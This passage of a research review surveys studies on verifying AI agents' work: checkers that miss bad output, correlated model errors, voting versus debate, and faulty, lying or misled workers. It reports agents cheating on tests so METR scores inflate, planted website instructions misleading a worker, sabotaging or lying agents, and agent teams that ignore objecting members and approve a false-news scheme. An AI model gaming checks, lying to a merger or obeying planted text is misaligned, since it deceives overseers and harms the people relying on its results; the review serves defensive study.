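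Bad work can also pass through repeated attempts. In research that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker looked for program changes that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. The same risk arises in the loop that Anthropic describes, in which a verifier sends rejected work back with feedback until it accepts a version. If the verifier has a 20% chance of missing each bad version, independently of the others, a worker that submits three bad versions has a 49% chance of getting one accepted. Anthropic advises developers to limit the number of rounds and to have a fallback when the limit is reached, such as calling a person.

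Cheating can make a test score nearly meaningless. METR, an independent evaluation group, tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate was about 11 hours if detected cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

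Models tend to write tests that are too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs let no attacks through but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

### Whether people would accept work that passes

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, judge changes on more than whether they pass tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 265 AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.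 Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes. Some were poorly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the original problem. The agents could not revise their work after feedback, so the result applies to first drafts.

Newer models also fall short of some workplace standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

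Maintainers can also approve work that is not good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) remeasured 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Eighteen met the paper's criterion for an improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests supplied with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the change had worked. A maintainer can check for this by running the new tests on the old code, where they should fail.

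Part of the explanation may be that maintainers merge many agent changes so quickly that they have little time to measure whether the program runs faster. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that maintainers merged 57% of agents' performance changes and 65% of people's. But the median time to merge was about two minutes for the merged agent changes, compared with 2.65 hours for the human ones.

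### How accurate model checkers are

Published accuracy figures can overstate how reliable a checker would be in practice. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini agreed with human judges on 48 of 50 answers, but it was shown the correct answers, which a company's checker usually doesn't have. Also, 43 of the 50 answers were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the judges on 43. Of the seven answers GPT-4.1-mini accepted, one was wrong.

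It also matters whether a check wrongly rejects good work or wrongly accepts bad work. In *D3-Gym* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 48 of 52 outputs, and in all four disagreements it rejected a good output. For the vendor, such errors would delay some legitimate access but keep unreviewed engineers out.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two common mistakes that stronger models make when checking work. A checker may treat partial evidence as full evidence, for example by accepting a vendor's submission of security documents as proof that the review is complete. It may also invent a requirement, for example by rejecting a sound contract because it lacks the exact phrase "security review". GPT-5.4 was strict in programming tasks, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, but more lenient in research tasks. A company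 therefore needs to test a checker on the kind of work it will check.

Using a more capable model as the checker can help considerably. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compared model checkers with Vouch, a specialised method for deciding which answers from AI-written simulators to trust. At equal acceptance rates, three checkers that used Claude Haiku accepted more wrong answers than Vouch did, for instance 1.1% against 0.2%. On one set of answers, however, a Claude Sonnet checker accepted 94.1% without accepting a wrong one, while Vouch accepted 84.2%.

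Some checkers approve work that has no real content. Gupta and Joshi report attacks that replaced an answer with a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. All four models are old, but the results show why a company should include deliberate attacks when it tests a checker.

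### Checkers that favour similar models

Models tend to rate their own output too highly, and using a different model as the checker only partly solves the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested whether checkers also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025).

Their measure of similarity corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If the results actually match on 91%, the simplest form of the measure gives

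(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The measure is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if their error patterns are identical. The full version also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option.

Nine models judged 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The study used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time, while that model scored 41% on the multiple-choice test. It judged Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time, while that model scored 51%.

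Goel and colleagues found that all nine checkers gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. These correlations, among models from 2025 or earlier, do not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. But a company still has reason to measure how far its worker's and checker's errors overlap, even if the two models come from different suppliers.

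### How many accepted results are still bad

Suppose workers return 1,000 results, 100 of them bad. A checker catches 80% of the bad results and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | 810 | 90 |
| Bad results | 20 | 80 |

Of the 830 accepted results, 20 (2.4%) are bad. More than half of the rejected results are good, so the company loses useful work unless someone reviews the rejections.

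This checker is right 89% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time but catch no errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the worker's actual errors. This checker accepts 20% of them. A company could estimate that rate by mixing known bad results into the work being checked, much as in Sarmenta's spot-checks.

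The 2.4% also depends on the worker. If half of all results were bad, 18% of those the same checker accepted would be bad. A better worker makes fewer errors, but they may be harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (Gupta and Joshi, 2025) found that a checker without the correct answers caught 68% of the errors of weak models but only 17% of those of stronger ones. In the example with 100 bad results, if the checker caught only 17% of them, 9.3% of the accepted results would be bad, about the same as when relying on the worker's own report.

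### Adding a second checker

Now suppose the company accepts a result only if two checkers approve it. Both have the original error rates. The table varies what share of the bad results missed by one checker are also missed by the other. In every row with a second checker, the two checkers' false alarms are independent.

| Second checker | Bad results accepted | Good results accepted | Share of accepted results that are bad |
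|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Catches 80% of the bad results that the first missed | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| Catches 40% of them | 12 | 729 | 1.6% |
| Catches none of them | 20 | 729 | 2.7% |

In the last row, the second checker makes the accepted results slightly worse on average, because it removes 81 good results and no bad ones.

Real checkers overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge how one sentence relates to another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two models' errors is φ, then k models provide about as much information as

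k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. Some items are ambiguous even to people, so these figures may not carry over to checks with a clear answer. But when the nine models judged which of two responses was better in a separate test, they were again worth about two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight checkers were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

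Repeating the whole job also catches only the errors that the workers do not share. The company should decide in advance how many repetitions to run and look at all the results. Otherwise a worker can repeat the job until it gets a favourable result, as the models did in Epoch AI's experiment.

### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Lean can confirm that a program satisfies a rule for every possible input, which tests cannot do when the inputs are unlimited. But someone first has to write the rule as a formal statement.

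Suppose the company numbers the days and writes its vendor rule as "the access day minus the review day is at least zero". If the days are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean never gives a result below zero. With access on day 1 and the review on day 31, the difference is 0 and the condition holds. It holds for every other pair of days too, so Lean would correctly accept a proof of the statement, even though the statement places no limit on when access can happen.

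In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and in 398 cases a computer certified the fault, for instance by giving a counterexample or showing that the theorem was trivial. They also found missing conditions and incorrect translations. Trivial statements raise a model's score because they are easy to prove, while false ones lower it because they have no valid proof.

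Asking a model to write the formal statement adds another chance of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, and the rest were wrong despite passing the proof step.

The company can test the statement itself on cases where it knows the right verdict. For example, access on day 1 with a review on day 31 should break the rule, and the faulty version fails that test. A person can also read a one-line rule more easily than the whole program that opens accounts. Neither step helps if the review date is false.

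## Experiments on combining agents' answers

The checks described so far apply to one result at a time. When several workers answer the same question, the merger also has to combine their answers into one.

### Four methods on one question

Suppose the company asks five workers for the earliest date the vendor's engineers may enter the network. Three read only the employee's request and answer 1 March. The other two notice that the vendor has until 31 March to pass its security review, and answer 1 April.

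| Method | How it works | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Code counts the answers | 1 March, by three votes to two |
| Selection by a judge | A model reads all five answers and picks one | 1 April, if the judge recognises the better reason |
| Discussion, then a vote | Workers read one another's answers and may change their own before code counts them | Either date, depending on who persuades whom |
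| Synthesis by a merger | A model writes a new answer from all five | 1 April with an explanation, or a compromise such as 15 March that still breaks the rule |

Voting on language models' answers became common with *self-consistency*, a method from 2022 that samples several lines of reasoning from one model and keeps the most frequent final answer. In 2023 Du and colleagues proposed *multi-agent debate*, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a model did better when it synthesized a new answer from several proposals than when it picked one, and that proposals from different models worked best. Later tests cast doubt on the value of both debate and mixing different models.

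### How much discussion adds to a vote

A debate usually ends in a vote, so any improvement could come from the discussion or from the vote. To separate the two, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) had five copies of a small model answer seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. It compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after several rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers.

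| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

All of the improvement came from the vote, and the debate then reversed part of it. With Qwen, this result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate lowered the score to 76%, below a single agent's. On the other six sets, Qwen's vote and its two-round debate both averaged about 73%. Llama's vote still led its debate by more than two points when arithmetic was excluded.

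Debate sometimes scored higher than voting. When the Qwen agents had roles such as doctor and psychologist, they scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% by voting. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the best debates roughly matched voting on the two sets tested.

Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why discussion may not help. A worker's belief can be pictured as an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. The worker draws a ball at random to choose its answer, then puts it back, so it is right 70% of the time. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer given, including its own. If five workers start with the same urn, their answers add an average of 3.5 right balls and 1.5 wrong ones to each urn. Each urn then holds an average of 10.5 right balls out of 15, which is still 70%. A particular discussion may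 move the workers towards the truth or away from it, but each worker's expected accuracy stays the same. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a *martingale*.

Discussion can even make the vote that follows less accurate, because all five workers have heard the same answers and any misleading ones affect them all. In this example, a vote of five is right 83.7% of the time before the discussion and 82.6% after one round.

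The theorem applies to workers that count answers without judging the reasons behind them. A worker that could recognise the better argument would add more balls for the answer it supports, and expected accuracy would rise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful discussion, but it shows that discussion raises expected accuracy only if something favours right answers. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

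Choi and colleagues then tried to steer the process toward correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's average rose to about 83%, but a company would not have an answer key. In a version that doesn't need one, agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, and the average reached 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

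### Diverse models or the best model

An agent that merges proposals by writing a new answer can take good parts from several of them. Proposals from different models vary more than proposals from one model, but some of the models will be weaker. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, measured this trade-off on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Qwen1.5-110B did the merging in both setups that combined answers.

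| Proposals | Score |
|---|---|
| WizardLM-2-8x22B alone, no merging | 53.1% |
| One from each of six models, including WizardLM | 59.1% |
| Six from WizardLM | 65.7% |

Combining answers from different models worked better than using the best model alone, but combining repeated answers from the best model worked better still. The other five models scored only 25% to 44% alone, so including them lowered the quality of the answers being merged.

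The merging model's own ability matters too. Another test used three small models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. The general model, Qwen2-7B, merged six proposals from various mixtures of the three. On code questions, the best mixture scored 47.0%, while the coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, scored 49.5% by itself. The best mixture on mathematics also scored lower than the mathematics model. A merging model that is weaker than the models it draws on can apparently turn some of their right answers into wrong ones.

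Li, Lin and colleagues estimated how much quality and diversity each contributed across about 70 mixtures per test. A one-standard-deviation increase in the proposals' average accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the test. The same increase in diversity went with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points.

Mixing models can therefore help somewhat if it doesn't lower their average quality much. After the merger combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, adding the equally accurate Llama-3.1-8B raised its score on general knowledge by about two points, but adding a model five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. Mixing equally accurate models does not always help, however. In a separate comparison, six proposals from Llama scored 71.3%, slightly more than three from each model.

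A mixture of models gives a company some protection when it doesn't know what kind of question will come next. When Li, Lin and colleagues pooled the three subjects, the best mixture scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six proposals from the model with the best overall average. Sending each question to the specialist in its subject raised the score to 62.7%, so recognising the type of question helped more than mixing models.

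### Models that share mistakes

Like the model checkers described earlier, workers that run on different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

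Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, as Goel and colleagues also found.

Shared mistakes also limit how well a judge can choose between answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues marked other models' answers using one model's answers as the key. This judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated stronger models, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. A judge that reads the workers' reasons might do better than this test suggests, since it could revise its own answer.

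Copies of one model can make the same choice even when the options are almost unlimited. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents built a computer game together. In an early version, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". No name was right or wrong, but if 18 of 30 agents gave the same date for a security review, whoever combined their answers would need to know whether they had found the same evidence or only shared a habit.

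### How to read "17.2 times"

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the claim that independent agents multiply errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models that range from GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first four tests, on web research, financial analysis, office tasks and planning in the game Minecraft, covered 180 combinations of model, test and agent arrangement. Two later tests, on software and command-line work, brought the total to 260. The success rates below are averages over the first four tests.

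| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Workers who debate until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator that checks and combines results | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, plus discussion among workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

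The last column cannot be the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The single agent fails 53.4% of the tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim, Gu and colleagues define that ratio separately and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table give 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 for independent workers and 1.01 for the orchestrator.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run's record. They are hard to interpret for independent workers, which do not coordinate and for which the paper's classification of errors lists no coordination failures. The factor also did not help to predict success once the analysis accounted for other features, such as efficiency.

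The program pasted the independent workers' outputs together without comparing them, so this setup did not test voting either. The workers' low success rate illustrates the harm of leaving out validation and aggregation.

The kind of task mattered more than the arrangement. In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because workers could research regulation, company filings and operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, every team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 56.8% of the time. The rate was 28.2% with an orchestrator and 17.0% with independent workers. The most robust pattern across the tests was that teams helped little or not at all once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

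### Facts that only one worker has

Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks to study how groups handle evidence that only some members have. The facts everyone shares favour the wrong choice, while the facts that reveal the right one are each known to only one member. In the vendor job, all four workers might know that a vendor is cheap and well reviewed, while each also knows of a different security problem.

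Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which talked and then voted on which of two options to choose in decisions such as hiring or investment. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs, but groups running on the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had all of it.

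Groups can also fail to use knowledge that a member has stated openly. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026; Stanford, Emory and Apple) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. In one task, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and one of them had the US Coast Guard's expert reasoning. The team's ranking contained 56% more error than the expert's own ranking. It contained 59% more when the others knew who the expert was, so the difficulty was evidently not in identifying the expert.

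The transcripts suggest that teams averaged their members' views instead of deferring to the expert. In a similar task set on the moon, the expert explained that a portable heater should rank low because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. Teams of eight also fell further short of the expert than smaller teams did. However, averaging limited the damage from an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking, so simply training agents to defer could make teams more vulnerable to sabotage.

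Pappu and colleagues also gave 100 questions from each of five benchmarks to teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, drawn from a list that ran from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These are averages over the five:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 55.0% |
| Discussion, then a vote | 60.8% |
| Best single model | 63.8% |
| At least one member is right | 73.9% |

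The paper's headline losses of 6.3% to 41.1% compare the discussing team with the last row, an ideal that no real method of combining answers could reach without already knowing the correct ones. Compared with the best single model, the team lost two points or less on four benchmarks and 10.5 points on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems.

Discussion beat the plain vote here, unlike in most of the tests by Choi and colleagues. This is probably because a weak model in a mixed team can adopt a strong one's answer before it votes, whereas Choi and colleagues mostly used equally able copies.

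### Objections that never reach the merger

A worker's objection can get lost in the same way as a fact. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a study from Anthropic and the research programmes Constellation and MATS. It tested teams and single agents on 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. In ten tasks, they wrote a consultant's proposal for a situation based on cases that US regulators had pursued, such as discriminatory lending by a bank that wanted to grow. In the other two, they wrote software. The ethics score for the proposals measured how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

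With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. People who judged a sample of the proposals also rated teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics score, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap on the model-graded scale.

The way the teams passed work along partly explains this. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. When an agent objected or refused, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mainly from those still taking part. Review did not reliably help. In one run, an agent proposed a way to recommend as much false news as possible, and the reviewing agent approved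 it despite having written a more balanced method itself.

The effect depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating hospital patients, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no gap, but this is only partly reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers should test the team of agents as well as the model it runs on.

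### Which method suits which output

The choice depends on what the workers return and on whether they have all seen the same evidence.

| Output | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A date, number or choice, from equally able workers with the same evidence | Majority vote, counted by code | The workers rarely share a mistake |
| The same, from workers of very different ability | The best worker alone, or a weighted vote | The company has measured their accuracy |
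| A conclusion from evidence spread among the workers | Synthesis by one agent that receives the facts themselves | The workers return evidence as well as verdicts |
| A report or other long text | Synthesis from several drafts by the best model | The merger is at least as able as the workers |
| A contract or program whose parts must fit together | Selection of one complete version, by tests where possible | The judge can recognise a good version |
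| A list of findings | Keep every finding that passes validation | Someone can check each finding separately |

The table leaves out discussion among agents because a simpler method usually does as well or better. Discussion may still be worth trying when no single agent can hold all the evidence, if tests show that the chosen model can bring out facts that only one agent has.

When agents produce lists, requiring them to agree can discard most of their findings. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws, while a team of 45 cooperating agents found 266 and used about four times as many tokens. Only 12 flaws appeared in both lists, partly because about half of the team's findings were in code that the separate agents had not been assigned. Accepting only flaws found by both groups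 would have discarded more than 95% of the total. Another agent could judge whether each of the team's findings was new and valid, so the team members did not need to agree.

An objection should be treated similarly, because the worker who raises it may be the only one who has seen the relevant rule. For the vendor's access date, the company could ask each worker to return both the date and the rule it relied on. If one worker cites the security review, the system should check that rule against the original policy before opening any accounts, even if the other four voted for 1 March.

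## Experiments with faulty, lying or compromised workers

If one worker cites the security review and four others do not, the lone worker may be the only careful one. It may also have made a mistake, or it may be lying. A bad result can reach the merger in four ways:

| Source of the bad result | In the vendor job | What an attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty worker | It misreads the register and reports that the vendor passed | Nothing, because there is no attacker |
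| Lying worker | It reports a pass that it made up | The worker |
| Misled worker | It obeys an instruction planted on the vendor's website and reports a pass | Text that the worker reads |
| Altered message | It reports "not passed", but the merger receives "passed" | The connection between the agents |

Studies do not always distinguish faulty workers from lying or compromised ones. Some call an agent "malicious" when it is only a weaker model that makes more mistakes, so their results provide little evidence of how a team would cope with a worker that lies.

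### One faulty worker in different teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six existing multi-agent systems that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. In some tests, a model rewrote the agent's instructions so that the agent still did its job but slipped in errors that were hard to notice. In others, a model replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in the agent's messages with wrong ones.

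| Team structure | How the agents work | Average drop in score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat | The agents all talk to one another | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others, who also talk to one another | 5.5 |

The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault), so the exact sizes are uncertain. The three structures ranked in the same order with both models and both kinds of fault.

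Huang and colleagues credit the overseeing agent's access to several versions of the same answer, so hierarchy itself may not be what protects these systems. For example, one of the hierarchical systems has two debaters and a judge, so an honest version always reaches the judge. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code. The vendor job has an orchestrator at the top, but it lacks this protection because each worker does a different part.

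Performance fell most on programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. Code that ran but behaved incorrectly did more harm than code with syntax errors, and a comment falsely stating that a bug had been fixed could lead agents in all six systems to accept the faulty code. Obvious errors occasionally improved the result, because another agent demanded a correction and the rewrite also removed an earlier mistake.

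Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. The *Challenger* adds a line to every agent's instructions that lets it question the work it receives. The *Inspector* is an extra agent that reads and corrects every message. These are the programming scores for Self-collaboration, a linear system with three agents:

| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty worker | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
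| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's headline claim that the remedies recover up to 96.4% of the loss comes from the middle row, where both together regain 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points. The same two methods produced the errors in every column, so nobody had adapted the errors to get past the Inspector. The Inspector was always honest. An attacker who controlled it could rewrite every message in the system.

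### A listener with one lying source

Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice a liar without being warned. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' areas overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

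Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One, "trust everyone", averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. The other, "learn who lies", ignores the lying scout once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two rules, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

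A source that lies at a fixed rate gives the listener many chances to catch it, while one that lies only on the most important decision does not. Making models more suspicious is not a complete remedy, since Anthropic warns that it would make them worse at the hidden-profile tasks, where one agent's unsupported fact should change the group's decision.

### Trusting the most confident worker

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports that a team of seven agents can reach the right answer even when six are malicious. The 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 limits allow far fewer liars. But the "malicious" agents in the paper's first experiments were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo working alongside GPT-4o-mini, and they made mistakes instead of lying. The researchers used only ten questions per test, chosen because strong models usually answer them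 correctly and weak ones often do not.

The method picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so one confident agent can outweigh six doubtful ones. When the agents stated their own confidence and all of them could communicate, the team answered 90% of the arithmetic questions correctly but only 30% of the safety questions. A second version used a small classifier to estimate confidence from the internal states of LLaMA-3-8B, and it scored 100% on both.

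A lying agent can claim any level of confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a team of seven in which one lying agent always claimed to be certain. After the agents exchanged answers, the accuracy of the honest GPT-4o-mini agents on 100 mathematics problems fell from 81% to 50%. The same method had apparently withstood six bad agents before.

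When most workers lie and give the same answer, that answer wins any equal vote. The vote doesn't show which side is honest, so the merger needs other information. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) weights each agent by its contributions to earlier questions and reports that this helps even when adversaries are the majority. As with Sarmenta's credibility scores, an agent could build a good record before it starts to lie.

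### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee and colleagues propose a method for agents that have no trusted merger. In *Self-Anchored Consensus*, each agent judges the others' answers for itself:

1. *Answer.* Each agent answers the question and has its own model score that answer from 0 to 1.
2. *Exchange.* It sends its answer to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with.
3. *Score.* It scores every answer it receives, ignoring any confidence that the sender states.
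4. *Drop the lowest F.* It looks only at the answers that scored below its own. It discards the F lowest of these, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. *Refine.* It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then writes a new answer or keeps its old one. It scores the result and returns to step 2.

With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls.

F is the largest number of bad neighbours that any reliable agent may have, whether those neighbours err or lie. The network must also be *(F + 1)-robust*. This means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Seven agents that are all neighbours of one another meet the condition for F = 3, because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside it. Seven agents in a chain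 fail even for F = 1, because if the chain is cut in two, no agent has more than one neighbour on the other side.

The condition ensures that discarding messages never splits the network into isolated parts, and that an agent never keeps an answer it scored below every reliable agent's answer. The remaining answers can still be false, because a convincing lie can get a high score.

The table shows how often the majority of all seven agents ended up with the right answer when every agent could communicate with every other. The first three tests had four strong agents, two weak but honest ones and one liar. The last test had four strong agents and three liars.

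| Test | Strong model | Weighting by stated confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 93.3% |

In the last row, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every question correctly before any exchange, so counting the first answers would have given the right result every time, by four votes to three. Six rounds of scoring and rewriting lowered that to 93.3%, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. A company that controls how its agents' answers are combined would do better to count the votes in code.

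Lee and colleagues also tested only one kind of attack, in which the liar sent a weak model's answer and claimed to be certain. Their method is designed to ignore claims of certainty. They did not test a liar that writes its answers to earn high scores from the other agents.

### Separate evaluators and a robust average

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which workers answer independently and separate evaluators score every answer on five criteria. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, and then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

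On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. Instead of running those votes, Jo and Park assumed for simplicity that the agents would accept a leader's answer ranked about a third or half of the way down the list. The comparison therefore shows the value of choosing a highly ranked answer more than any resistance to lying agents.

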